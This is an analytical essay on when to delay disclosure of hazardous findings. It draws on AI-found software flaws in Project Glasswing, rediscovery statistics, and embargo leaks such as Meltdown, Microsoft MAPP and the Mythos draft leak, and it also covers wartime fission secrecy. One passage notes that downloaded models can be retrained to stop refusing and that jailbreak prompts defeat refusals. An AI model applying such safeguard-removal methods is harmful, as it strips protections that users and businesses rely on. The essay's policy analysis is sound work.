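In June Project Glasswing added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, which would give defenders a head start of roughly that length. The head start may have been even shorter, since Axios reported the same month that some open-source models were already about as good at finding flaws. In October Anthropic moved the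 project's members into a wider programme with three levels of access for verified security professionals.

Organizations that fixed their own code had sharply different results from volunteers who received outside reports. Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single Firefox release while testing Mythos. Companies using another Anthropic product, which runs a less capable model on their own code, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

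Anthropic keeps a public ledger for open-source software. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the number of reports and fixes in May. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) and *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) follow the ledger through the autumn.

| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Fixed |
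|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | About 2,100 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | Unclear | 217 |

VulnCheck, a security company, calls this "a staggering failure". Maintainers have fixed about 0.6% of the findings, but that figure understates how often they fix the flaws they are told about. In September, roughly nine in ten findings had not yet reached the ledger or a maintainer. Among the flaws that Anthropic had reported, maintainers had fixed about one in ten. The ledger also misses some fixes. It covers only open-source projects, and VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed.

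Even so, fixes are falling further behind. In the two months to November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes. Part of the delay is deliberate, because some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In May, Anthropic held 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported. For flaws like these, the window was running before the people who could write a patch knew about them.

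A rough calculation supports the maintainers' request. Anthropic's reports in May averaged about six per project, and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. A maintainer who handled one flaw at a time would need about 11 weeks, just inside a 90-day deadline. But Mythos had flagged up to 23 possible flaws per project, which would take the same person more than ten months. The actual burden varies between projects, and many of the flaws are minor, but maintainers also receive reports from other people's AI systems.

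When reports arrive faster than maintainers can handle them, the backlog keeps growing, so a longer window helps only briefly. More people, reports that include a tested patch, or fewer false alarms would help. Anthropic paid outside firms to check findings, and by May reviewers had assessed 1,752 possible serious flaws and found that 90.6% were real. In October, Anthropic launched an opt-in scanning service for projects, which VulnCheck says leaves the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they did not describe vulnerabilities, and rated another six as low severity. The Center for Internet Security blames such backlogs for the closure of reporting programmes at curl and HackerOne.

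It's unclear how many attacks the project prevented. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a similarly low rate for AI-discovered flaws in general. VulnCheck interprets its result as a sign that the flaws were of little use to attackers, but successful early patching would also produce a low number. Attackers also ignore most flaws, regardless of who finds them.

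Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost nothing had been patched, that something about the data seemed "fishy" and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Withholding details of unpatched flaws is reasonable, but Anthropic could still publish the dates on which each maintainer received a report and issued a fix, without naming the projects. Outsiders could then see whether the time went on checking, reporting or repair.

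### How long each repair takes

The right length for a delay depends mainly on what has to change and how many people have to change it.

| What needs repair | Who has to act | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Software that updates itself | The maker | One to three months |
| Software in medical devices or industrial equipment | The maker, then each operator | Six months to several years |
| A model that a company hosts | That company | Days for a filter, weeks or months for retraining |
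| A model that people have downloaded | Everyone with a copy | No delay is long enough |
| A technical standard | A standards body, then makers and users | Five to fifteen years |

The existing deadlines of 30 to 90 days are about right for software that updates itself, provided the maker has staff to write the patch. The maker should also keep the fix out of its public source code until users can install it, because a public fix can reveal the flaw. Mozilla has shortened the gap between publishing a fix in source code and delivering it to users by issuing small Firefox updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. Operators of hospital or factory equipment may have to wait for scheduled maintenance, so a deadline that suits a browser will not protect them. They need other defences, such as keeping the equipment off the open internet.

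Unlike most software makers, a company that hosts a model controls every copy, so when it adds a filter or replaces the model, all users get the new version immediately. Attackers also can't compare the old and new models line by line, although they can try many prompts to find out what the company has blocked. A delay of about 30 days should therefore be enough for a first defence. If the flaw requires retraining, the company could ask for a longer delay by committing to a date for the new model.

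For a model that people have already downloaded, a delay helps only if there is a defence outside the model. The delay should then last as long as that defence takes to build. If a downloaded model could design dangerous proteins, for example, the delay should last as long as DNA synthesis companies need to improve their screening.

For many safety findings about downloaded models, even a short delay has little value. Anyone with a copy can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, so one more prompt that defeats its refusals adds little to what an attacker can already do. But a business that relies on those refusals in its own product needs to know that they fail. The developer has the most control before release, when it can still fix a flaw in every copy or decide not to publish the model.

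Standards take longest to replace because people have to agree on a new one before anyone can install it. NIST began working on encryption that can withstand quantum computers in 2016, when, as Carlini and colleagues note, such computers were probably more than a decade away. It published the first finished standards eight years later, and users then had to start adopting them. At the hypothetical failure rate of 0.4 a year from the first section, a secret has a 4% chance of lasting eight years. Someone who finds a weakness in a standard therefore can't expect to keep it secret until the replacement is in place. A better plan is to warn users early, so they can begin moving to something else, and withhold only the method of attack.

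## How soon someone else finds the same thing

That 4% depends on an invented failure rate, most of which represents independent rediscovery. A long delay can keep a finding from attackers for years if rediscovery is rare, but if several groups are about to make the same discovery, the delay mostly keeps it from defenders. The best measurements of rediscovery come from software security, but even there, estimates of how many flaws someone else finds within 90 days differ more than twentyfold.

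### Counting duplicate discoveries of software flaws

In 2004 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that programs contain so many flaws that an attacker is unlikely to find the same one as a friendly researcher. Reporting flaws would then do harm, because the reports and patches would teach attackers about flaws they would never have found. A year later Ozment tested this claim in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, using Microsoft's security bulletins, which credited outside finders with 182 flaws from 2002 to 2004. He checked the finders' own reports, wrote to some of the finders, and confirmed that 14 of the flaws, or 7.7%, had more than one independent finder before Microsoft released a patch.

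The 7.7% figure covers only the time between the first report and the patch, which Ozment thought was usually less than three months. People often quote it beside yearly rates, but at a steady pace, 7.7% in 90 days would come to about 28% in a year.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reached a much lower figure. They studied 207 flaws that a private research group had gathered over 14 years, a collection they considered similar to what a government might keep for its own use. According to the news site CyberScoop, someone else had independently found and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years.

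The same year, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted duplicate reports of serious flaws in four open-source products in *Taking Stock*. They first put the rate at 15–20% a year, but soon had to correct it. Herr and Schneier (2017) explained in *What You See Is What You Get* that many duplicates in the Chrome browser's records came from Google's automatic testing software, or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. The revised study covers 2,679 flaws and finds duplicates for 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for the Firefox browser, 21.9% for Android phones and 3.5% for OpenSSL, an encryption library.

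The RAND figure is lower largely because it covers a different kind of flaw. Someone who keeps a flaw for spying has reason to prefer one that others will miss, while people who report flaws to Google for a reward submit whatever they find. Clients of Bugcrowd, a company that runs such reward programmes, received duplicate reports for 16.9% of the most severe flaws but for more than a quarter of those in the next two severity grades, which supports this explanation.

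The studies also counted different events. Ablon and Bogart counted a second discovery only once it was public, so if the second finder gave the software's maker 90 days to fix the flaw, they would not count the discovery until the 90 days ended. Herr and colleagues counted the second private report, so they missed anything found after the patch, when nobody has much reason to report the flaw again.

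Estimates of rediscovery also depend on how well discoveries are recorded. Two groups found OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one, so the study missed the best-known duplicate. For other OpenSSL flaws, the researchers had to infer whether two finders had worked together from how their names were joined. They read "and" as a collaboration and "&" as separate discoveries.

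It's also hard to tell whether the second finder was independent. Several of the Android duplicates were in Stagefright, a component for playing media in which a researcher had announced a serious flaw in 2015. The publicity probably led other people to look there.

### From a yearly rate to 90 days

If a share *r* of flaws is found again each year at a steady pace, the chance that someone finds a given flaw again within 90 days is

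1 − (1 − *r*)^(90/365)

RAND's estimate of 5.7% gives about 1.4%, and the withdrawn estimate of 15–20% gives 4–5%. The last row of the table is a hypothetical case in which someone else finds half of the remaining flaws every month.

| Source of the rate | Found again within a year | Expected within 90 days at a steady pace | Observed at about 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon | 5.7% | 1.4% | 0.87% |
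| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 10.8% | 2.8% | 9.5% |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | 5.9% | 20.2% |
| Half-life of one month (invented) | Nearly all | 87% | – |

The observed rate of rediscovery isn't steady. For Chrome and Android, most duplicates arrived in the first month. If Chrome's first-month rate of 6.9% had continued, more than half of its flaws would have had a second finder within a year. Duplicates cluster early partly because the counting stopped when the patch came out, but also because some flaws are harder to find than others. Several people find an easy flaw almost at once, while a hard one can stay hidden for years.

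Dividing a yearly rediscovery rate by four is not a sound way to judge whether a 90-day delay is safe. For flaws that people report to software makers, the chance of rediscovery within 90 days was already 10–20% before people began using AI systems to search for them. For flaws as obscure as those in the RAND collection, it was probably a few per cent at most.

These differences could change the decision to delay. Suppose defenders need six months on average and the leak rate is 0.1 a year, the invented figure from the first section. If publication waits for them, then at RAND's rate of rediscovery they finish before the finding leaks or someone else rediscovers it about 93% of the time. With a half-life of one month, that falls to 19%. In that case, immediate publication would reduce users' exposure if it made the defenders just a quarter faster.

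### When many people use the same tools

Ozment suggested that two people may find the same flaw because they use similar tools, search the same small but important part of a program, or have both just heard about a new kind of flaw. AI has made it much more common for people to use similar tools.

Willy Tarreau wrote in a comment reposted by Willison (2026) that the Linux kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day. He said most were correct and that duplicates now arrived every day, which had "never happened before". Later in April, the kernel developer greg k-h (2026) added that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix.

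Neither developer gave a rate, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If one flaw in ten gets a second report within five days, and that rate stays constant, the half-life is about 33 days. The last row of the table may therefore be realistic for kernel flaws found by AI, at least the easier ones.

Samba, a program for sharing files between computers, has a somewhat lower rate. Bagnall (2026), one of its developers, estimated in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that people report "maybe a third" of its valid security flaws more than once. That corresponds to a half-life of about seven weeks if the flaws stay private for 30 days, or about five months if they stay private for 90 days.

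Bagnall also noticed that the invalid reports were "all invalid in their own ways". *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a test by the security company Snyk, found the same pattern by running each model five times on the same code. When a model found a flaw on Snyk's reference list, it found it in all five runs 85% of the time. Only 14% of the models' other reports, many of them probably false alarms, recurred in every run. Two people who use the same model are therefore more likely to share its real discoveries than its mistakes. The 85% probably overstates the overlap for difficult flaws, because Snyk's own scanning software produced the reference list, which therefore contained only flaws that an existing tool could find.

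*HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether ten models below the frontier could rediscover 95 flaws that AI systems had found in real software. Together they found 84. The best single model found 65 in four runs, and a typical model found about two thirds as many flaws in one run as in four. Twelve runs across three cheap models found 70 and cost $66 in total. An attacker without access to the best model can therefore make up much of the difference by running several weaker ones.

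Harder flaws showed much less overlap. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested whether three models could find six flaws associated with Anthropic's Mythos, with three attempts at each. GPT-5.5 found three, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2, a model that anyone can download, found none. Six flaws are too few to give a reliable rediscovery rate, but the result is a reason not to treat every AI discovery as already public.

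Tests like these measure how likely a model is to find a flaw when someone runs it on the right software. The rate of rediscovery also depends on how often people scan that software. If other people scan a program *s* times a year and each scan has a chance *p* of finding the flaw, the yearly rate is roughly *s* × *p*. With a *p* of one half, a scan every three weeks gives a half-life of about one month. People probably scan widely used software such as the kernel far more often than that. At the same *p*, a program scanned once every two years has a half-life of nearly three years. The formula somewhat overstates the rate, because a model that misses a flaw once is more likely to miss it again.

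Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, wrote that AI-detected bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware. I think he is right about the kernel, but someone who used a restricted model to find a flaw in a little-known program has much less reason to assume that others have found it too.

Bagnall still saw reason to coordinate fixes despite all the duplicates, because models also make it easier to turn a patch into an attack, so it helps if everyone affected can patch at the same time. Samba has therefore kept roughly its old procedure.

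All these duplicates come from people who reported what they found, which attackers don't do. Attackers have used only about 1% of the flaws found with AI, which CyberScoop says is about the same share as for other flaws. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) compared a decade of public records and found that the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, while the time from disclosure to attack did not change noticeably. If attackers were finding most of these flaws during the embargo, more attacks should have begun before disclosure. The public records would miss attacks that nobody noticed, but they suggest that a half-life measured from reported duplicates overstates the immediate danger.

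### Multiple discovery in science

Many hazardous findings are more like scientific discoveries than software flaws. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that it is normal in science for more than one person to make the same discovery independently. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 such cases, of which 179 involved two discoverers and the rest involved three or more. Merton also thought that many discoveries look unique only because others gave up the same work when they saw the result in print.

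A list of discoveries made independently by more than one person or team can't give a rate of rediscovery, because it leaves out the discoveries that nobody else was close to making. It's also easy to count two merely similar results as the same discovery. Michaël Bikard made the search more systematic by looking for papers from about the same time that later researchers repeatedly cite together. This method finds pairs that specialists treat as equivalent, but only when both teams publish.

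Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a better source in the Protein Data Bank, where biologists deposit the structures of proteins. The bank records the date of each deposit but usually keeps the structure confidential until the paper describing it appears. If a second team deposits the same structure before the first team's becomes public, the two were probably working independently. Hill and Stein used these races to study the losing teams, which usually still published but received about a fifth fewer citations than the winners. Their method is more relevant to publication delays than their result, because confidential, dated deposits reveal rediscoveries that a search of published papers would miss.

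Duplicate discoveries of protein structures are unusually easy to recognize, because two teams can agree on what they are trying to find. New ways to train an AI model have no such shared definition, so two laboratories might reach the same improvement by different routes and never realize it.

### Secrets that lasted for years in cryptography

In two well-documented cases, cryptographic findings stayed secret for years. In the first, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key encryption, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. James Ellis showed in 1970 that this was possible. Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974.

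Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, together with an equivalent of Williamson's method. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced an equivalent of Cocks's method. GCHQ didn't acknowledge its own work until 1997.

Ellis's idea of public-key encryption stayed secret for about six years, and the two methods for about four and two years, respectively. But after Diffie and Hellman showed that public-key encryption was possible, other researchers needed only about a year to find the method that Cocks had kept secret. Cocks had found it soon after a colleague told him of Ellis's idea. Both events fit Bostrom's concept of an idea hazard, in which knowing that something can be done gives a capable person much of what they need to do it.

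Differential cryptanalysis, which attacks a cipher by comparing how it scrambles pairs of slightly different messages, stayed secret longer. IBM's researchers found it in 1974 while designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard. The National Security Agency (NSA), which already knew of the technique, asked them to keep it secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered and published it around 1990, and in 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed his team's earlier discovery.

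During those 16 years, the people who knew the secret used it for defence, since IBM had strengthened the standard against the attack. Other designers kept building ciphers without knowing about it. FEAL, a Japanese cipher published in 1987, proved badly vulnerable once Biham and Shamir described the technique. The secrecy protected users of the standard, but it left users of other ciphers with a weakness that the NSA could have warned them about.

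Neither case shows that a similar secret would last as long today. Few people outside governments and large companies studied cryptography in the 1970s, and they had no AI systems to do the searching. The sample is also biased, because the public hears about a secret discovery only if someone admits to it.

### GPT-2 and the lag of open models

Secrets in AI have not lasted as long. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published a paper about the model but released only a small version. Six months later, in August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, released their own full-size model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the full-size original in November, nine months after the announcement.

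The students replicated the model rather than rediscovering it independently, since they had OpenAI's description to work from. Their replication shows that a developer gains little by withholding a model after publishing most of what others need to build one. Even so, the six months may have helped anyone preparing for machine-written text.

A similar lag now separates the best restricted models from those that anyone can download. Lbath and colleagues rated AI systems by how much of the work of finding and fixing flaws they could do without human help. By October 2025, some systems could find flaws, prove they were real and fix them on their own. Downloadable models became comparably independent at finding and proving flaws within months, though the evidence on fixing them is thinner.

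If a finding needs a model that only a few laboratories have, rival laboratories with access may rediscover it quickly, but most attackers can't. The attackers' chances jump once somebody releases a comparable model for download, so the time until that release matters. If a finder expects the release in six months and spends four of them checking the result, defenders can expect only two months to prepare, however long the official delay is.

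The lag is only a rough guide, because ratings of independence don't show whether a downloaded model can find the same flaws. Kimi K2 failed on the Mythos-linked flaws, which suggests that downloaded models may take longer than the lag to find the hardest ones. But *HoF-Bench* shows that an attacker can find many of the same flaws with a weaker model than the finder's.

### Two refutations of one hypothesis

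In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. Under the hypothesis, every method for solving 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions can all hold at once, needs at least about 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables and *c* is some positive constant. Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's method as roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*). Since √log *n* grows without limit, this running time eventually falls below 2^(*cn*) however small *c* is.

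In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reports that one of its internal models found the core of the paper's method on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI released its own result on 26 October. By 1 November, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), who write a blog about theoretical computer science, were discussing both results. If Anthropic had started a 30-day publication delay on the day of its discovery, OpenAI's release would have ended it after ten days.

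The hypothesis had gone unrefuted for about 25 years. If each company had a steady chance of refuting it, averaging once in 25 years, the second would have had about a one in 300 chance of succeeding within a month of the first. Something must have made both succeed at around the same time.

The most obvious cause is that the two companies' models are alike. Both companies train large models on much of the same scientific literature, and both had recently built models capable of difficult mathematical research. The prompts are likely to be alike too, since anyone testing such a model will try the famous open problems. On 5 October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams had also refuted two related hypotheses with the help of an Anthropic model, which gave anyone who read their paper a good reason to test the remaining ones.

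Neither company necessarily copied the other. Even if each reached its result without being told of the other's, the two results are poor evidence of how often unrelated researchers would find the same thing. They are better evidence of how quickly one leading AI laboratory can match another.

### Searches that begin with a rumour

A month earlier, a rumour had prompted a search that led to a major result on whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down by producing infinite speeds. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent most of a year on related problems and made a breakthrough on 15 August.

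OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company's researchers heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions that includes the Navier–Stokes problem. Partly because of the rumour, they set an unreleased model to work on all the open Millennium problems. About 88 hours after the first agents started, the system had a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down.

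The rumour was wrong. Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a version of the problem for the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's viscosity, but had not finished the Navier–Stokes case. So a rumour can start a successful search even if the result it describes doesn't exist yet.

People disagree about how much else OpenAI learned. Buckmaster alleges, according to Scientific American, that OpenAI turned to "forcing", the version of the problem with an outside force on the fluid, after hearing of the pair's work. OpenAI replies that it gave different groups of agents every version of the problem, and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It admits it can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If that happened, two discoveries could be connected even though nobody at the second laboratory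 knew about the first.

Software maintainers have seen the same effect on a smaller scale. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) describes what happened to Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the programming language OCaml. About ten minutes after developers shared a patch for discussion, someone began probing his website for the flaw. That was a response to published code, so it doesn't count as rediscovery. But Madhavapeddy also reports that his own AI agents could find the flaw when given only a rough idea of what it was about (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*).

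This weakens Project Zero's argument that attackers gain almost nothing from its early notices, which name the product but not the flaw. A product's name is a much vaguer hint than the one Madhavapeddy gave his agents, and it may still be too vague to help with a large program, but it could be enough to make searching a small one worthwhile.

What a finder should do also depends on whether rediscovery would be independent or prompted. If others would find the result without any hint, keeping its existence secret gains little, and the finder should warn defenders quickly. If they would start looking only after hearing a rumour, the finder can lower the rate of rediscovery by telling fewer people and revealing less about the subject. A count of rediscoveries that mixes the two kinds can't show which case applies.

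### How to measure the rate

Most existing data can't show whether someone else privately found the same thing first, because researchers see only what people publish or report to one company. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mobile apps, counts 23 flaws as previously unreported, but explains that this means only that they were missing from the public record and that its own team hadn't reported them before. Someone else could have reported any of them privately.

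A better record would list every finding that its finder intends to withhold, including those that nobody finds again. For each, it would give the dates of discovery and reporting, the tools and models used, and any hint the finder had received. Software makers could supply much of this by recording duplicates consistently. For AI research, a neutral body could hold dated descriptions in confidence, much as the Protein Data Bank holds unpublished structures. Someone both finders trust would have to compare the descriptions themselves, because two descriptions of the same finding would produce different hashes.

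The analysis also has to allow for findings that stop being secret before anyone else reports them. If a maker patches a flaw after 20 days, nobody can tell whether a second report would have arrived on day 60. Statisticians handle this by taking the findings that are still secret at the start of each week and calculating what share of them someone else finds during that week. Multiplying together the shares that nobody else finds each week gives the chance that a finding goes 90 days without being rediscovered, and the method doesn't assume a steady rate of rediscovery. If Herr and colleagues had been able to do this, their figures would have been easier to compare with RAND's.

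Attackers won't register their discoveries, so researchers would have to look for them in records of past attacks, as Bilge and Dumitras did. An experiment could measure more directly how much a rumour alone speeds up discovery. Researchers could give the same software to separate teams that have no contact with each other, vary which model each team uses, and tell a randomly chosen half of the teams that the software contains a serious flaw. They could then compare how quickly the two halves find it.

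## Whether embargoes hold: leaks, broken agreements and telling silences

An embargo can fail even if nobody else makes the discovery. The calculation in the first section used a separate rate for leaks, *b*, with an invented value of 0.1 a year, which assumes they are rare. Past cases don't provide a better number, but they show how embargoes fail, often without anyone breaking a promise.

### Fixes that outsiders can see

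In June 2017 Google's Project Zero told chip companies about the processor flaws later named Meltdown and Spectre. Processors save time by running some instructions before checking that they are allowed. If the check fails, the processor discards the result, but the work leaves traces in the chip, as Communications of the ACM explains. A malicious program can use those traces to read data it should not have access to. The companies agreed to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018.

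The flaws were still secret, but Linux developers write their code in public, so anyone could watch them build the fix for Meltdown. This fix separates the memory map of the operating system's core from the maps that ordinary programs use. The developers presented it as a defence against an older, milder problem, but that didn't explain why they were hurrying to include a change that slowed computers down. One observer, quoted by Willison (2018), thought the change had "all the markings of a security patch" with a deadline. On 26 December an engineer at the chip maker AMD explained in a public message why its processors didn't need the change, which gave readers a rough idea of what kind of attack to look for.

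The news site The Register published a story about the flaws on 2 January. Google (2018) announced them the next day, six days early, because press reports and growing speculation had raised the risk of attacks.

The secret had lasted about seven months, which Willison found remarkable given how many people and companies knew. The last few days still mattered because many engineers were using them to test their patches, according to All About Circuits. Some defenders were also left out of the embargo. ITPro's *Intel didn’t warn US-CERT of Meltdown and Spectre until hacks were public* reports that the US government's computer emergency team learned of the flaws only when the public did.

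Someone who finds a flaw can reduce this risk by asking defenders to prepare their fixes in private and release them at the same time. This is difficult for open-source software, and harder now that language models can check every public change for signs of a hidden flaw.

### Partners who pass details on

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives security companies early details of flaws in Microsoft's products so they can update their own protections. Members sign a confidentiality agreement and typically get the details two weeks before the patch, according to *Microsoft reportedly cuts China's early access to bug disclosures, PoC exploit code* (2025).

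Microsoft has publicly blamed a named member for one breach. In March 2012, days after Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows' remote desktop feature, code for attacking it appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, who had found the flaw, recognized data in the code from his confidential report. That May, Microsoft expelled Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese security company, for breaking its agreement.

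The evidence of a leak is weaker in two episodes that did more damage. Attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email software surged in late February 2021, shortly after MAPP members received sample attack code and a few days before Microsoft released patches on 2 March. The press reported that some of the attackers' tools resembled the sample, and Microsoft investigated whether a partner had leaked it. But the first known attacks came in early January, about seven weeks before members received the code, so a leak might explain the surge but not how the first attackers learned of the flaws.

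The second episode involved SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within organizations. In May 2025 a researcher won $100,000 at a hacking contest for demonstrating an attack on it, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws*. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* reports that Microsoft notified MAPP members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft saw attacks from 7 July and released its first patch on 8 July.

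The timing is suspicious, but other explanations fit too. The contest had shown publicly that someone could break into SharePoint, so others may have started looking for a way in. The first patch was also incomplete, and Krebs (2025) reports that attackers were exploiting the remaining gaps when Microsoft issued an emergency update on 20 July. They could have learned about those gaps from the patch, although this can't explain attacks that began the day before its release.

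Microsoft changed the programme without publicly establishing that there had been a leak. In July 2025 it limited early access for members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). These members now get a general written description instead of working attack code, according to *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025). This is a reasonable precaution even if no member leaked anything, because these members are still warned but a potential leaker has less to pass on. However, their customers may have to wait longer for protection.

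### Laws that require disclosure to a government

The law can also require a company to break an embargo. China's rules on software flaws, which took effect on 1 September 2021, require organizations doing business in the country to report flaws to the government within 48 hours of discovery, according to Duo. If this duty applied to a company that learned of a flaw at the start of a 90-day embargo, the Chinese government would know about the flaw for at least 88 of the 90 days.

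The Chinese government enforces the rules. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used free software package, and told its developers. The industry ministry then suspended an information-sharing arrangement with Alibaba's cloud business because the business had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry as well.

Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, found that the ministry shares the reports with other government bodies, including some tied to Chinese intelligence. The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’* describes the result as a supply of flaws for state-sponsored hackers, who would otherwise have to find or buy them. Cary and Del Rosso's study shows that hackers working for the state could get the reports, which is enough to worry anyone planning an embargo. Tracing a particular attack to a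 particular report is much harder, because the hackers might have found the same flaw themselves.

Some also feared that the rules would discourage Chinese researchers from reporting flaws to foreign companies at all. *Dragon Tails* (2022), a report by the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, compared how often software makers credited Chinese researchers before and after the rules took effect. It tentatively found no effect for five large companies, according to SC Magazine. Since the report came out only about a year after the rules took effect, it could have missed a slower decline. It also couldn't show whether the Chinese government had used the flaws before the software makers patched them.

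Even an honest employee may have a legal duty to report the flaw, so a finder can't solve this problem by choosing more trustworthy people. Excluding every company that operates in China would leave out many large phone and computer makers, whose customers need the patches. The finder can instead tell those companies later, when a fix is nearly ready, or tell them what to change without explaining how to attack the flaw. Neither option works well if the company has to write the fix itself.

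### Accidents

Anthropic had planned to give defenders a head start when it introduced its Mythos model. On 26 March 2026, 12 days before the launch, Fortune revealed that the model existed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reports that a draft announcement was in a public data store. The draft described Mythos as far better than other models at carrying out cyberattacks.

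The system Anthropic used to manage its website made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*). Anyone who knew how to request them could access nearly 3,000 unpublished files without logging in. Anthropic blamed human error and closed public access to the files after Fortune contacted it. Five days later, Fortune reported that Anthropic had also accidentally released the source code of its programming tool Claude Code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*).

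The Mythos accident revealed the model's existence and what it could do, but not the model itself or the details of the flaws it had found, so attackers gained little they could use directly. Competitors learned that such a model was possible, which might have encouraged them to look for similar abilities in their own models. Rumours about AI-discovered encryption weaknesses raised the same concern in November 2026.

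The leak also came from preparing for publication. A company may guard a dangerous finding in its research systems, then copy a summary into a website system that press officers and designers use. The summary needs the same protection as the research until the announcement. Nolan notes that AI coding tools have made it easier to search public systems for misplaced files, so companies have less time to notice such mistakes.

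### An agreement that failed, and a silence that somebody noticed

Physicists tried something close to a modern embargo in 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that splitting uranium atoms could start a chain reaction powerful enough for a bomb. Szilard and his friends sent colleagues abroad a plan, which Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret*. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately.

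Leading British physicists agreed to support the plan. Enrico Fermi, who worked with Szilard at Columbia University, disliked secrecy but had agreed to hold back his own results. The plan collapsed because Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join. They doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement and thought that private copies would reach Germany anyway. An American news release also contributed to their refusal, because it wrongly implied that a Washington laboratory had already announced the team's main result.

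On 22 April the French published their estimate of how many neutrons each split atom releases, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

A second attempt succeeded in 1940, after the war had begun. In June, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, began asking American journals to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled all US publication on the subject. It let harmless papers through and held back the rest. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) gives the example of two papers on the discovery of plutonium, which *Physical Review* received in early 1941 and printed in April 1946.

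The secrecy probably had a large effect. Shortly before Breit's committee existed, Fermi reluctantly agreed to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a nuclear reactor. German scientists later measured carbon, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might have changed the course of the war.

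Papers on fission had filled the journals, then almost disappeared. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked for recent work on the subject and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published any for two years, according to Linda Hall Library. He concluded that those countries were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

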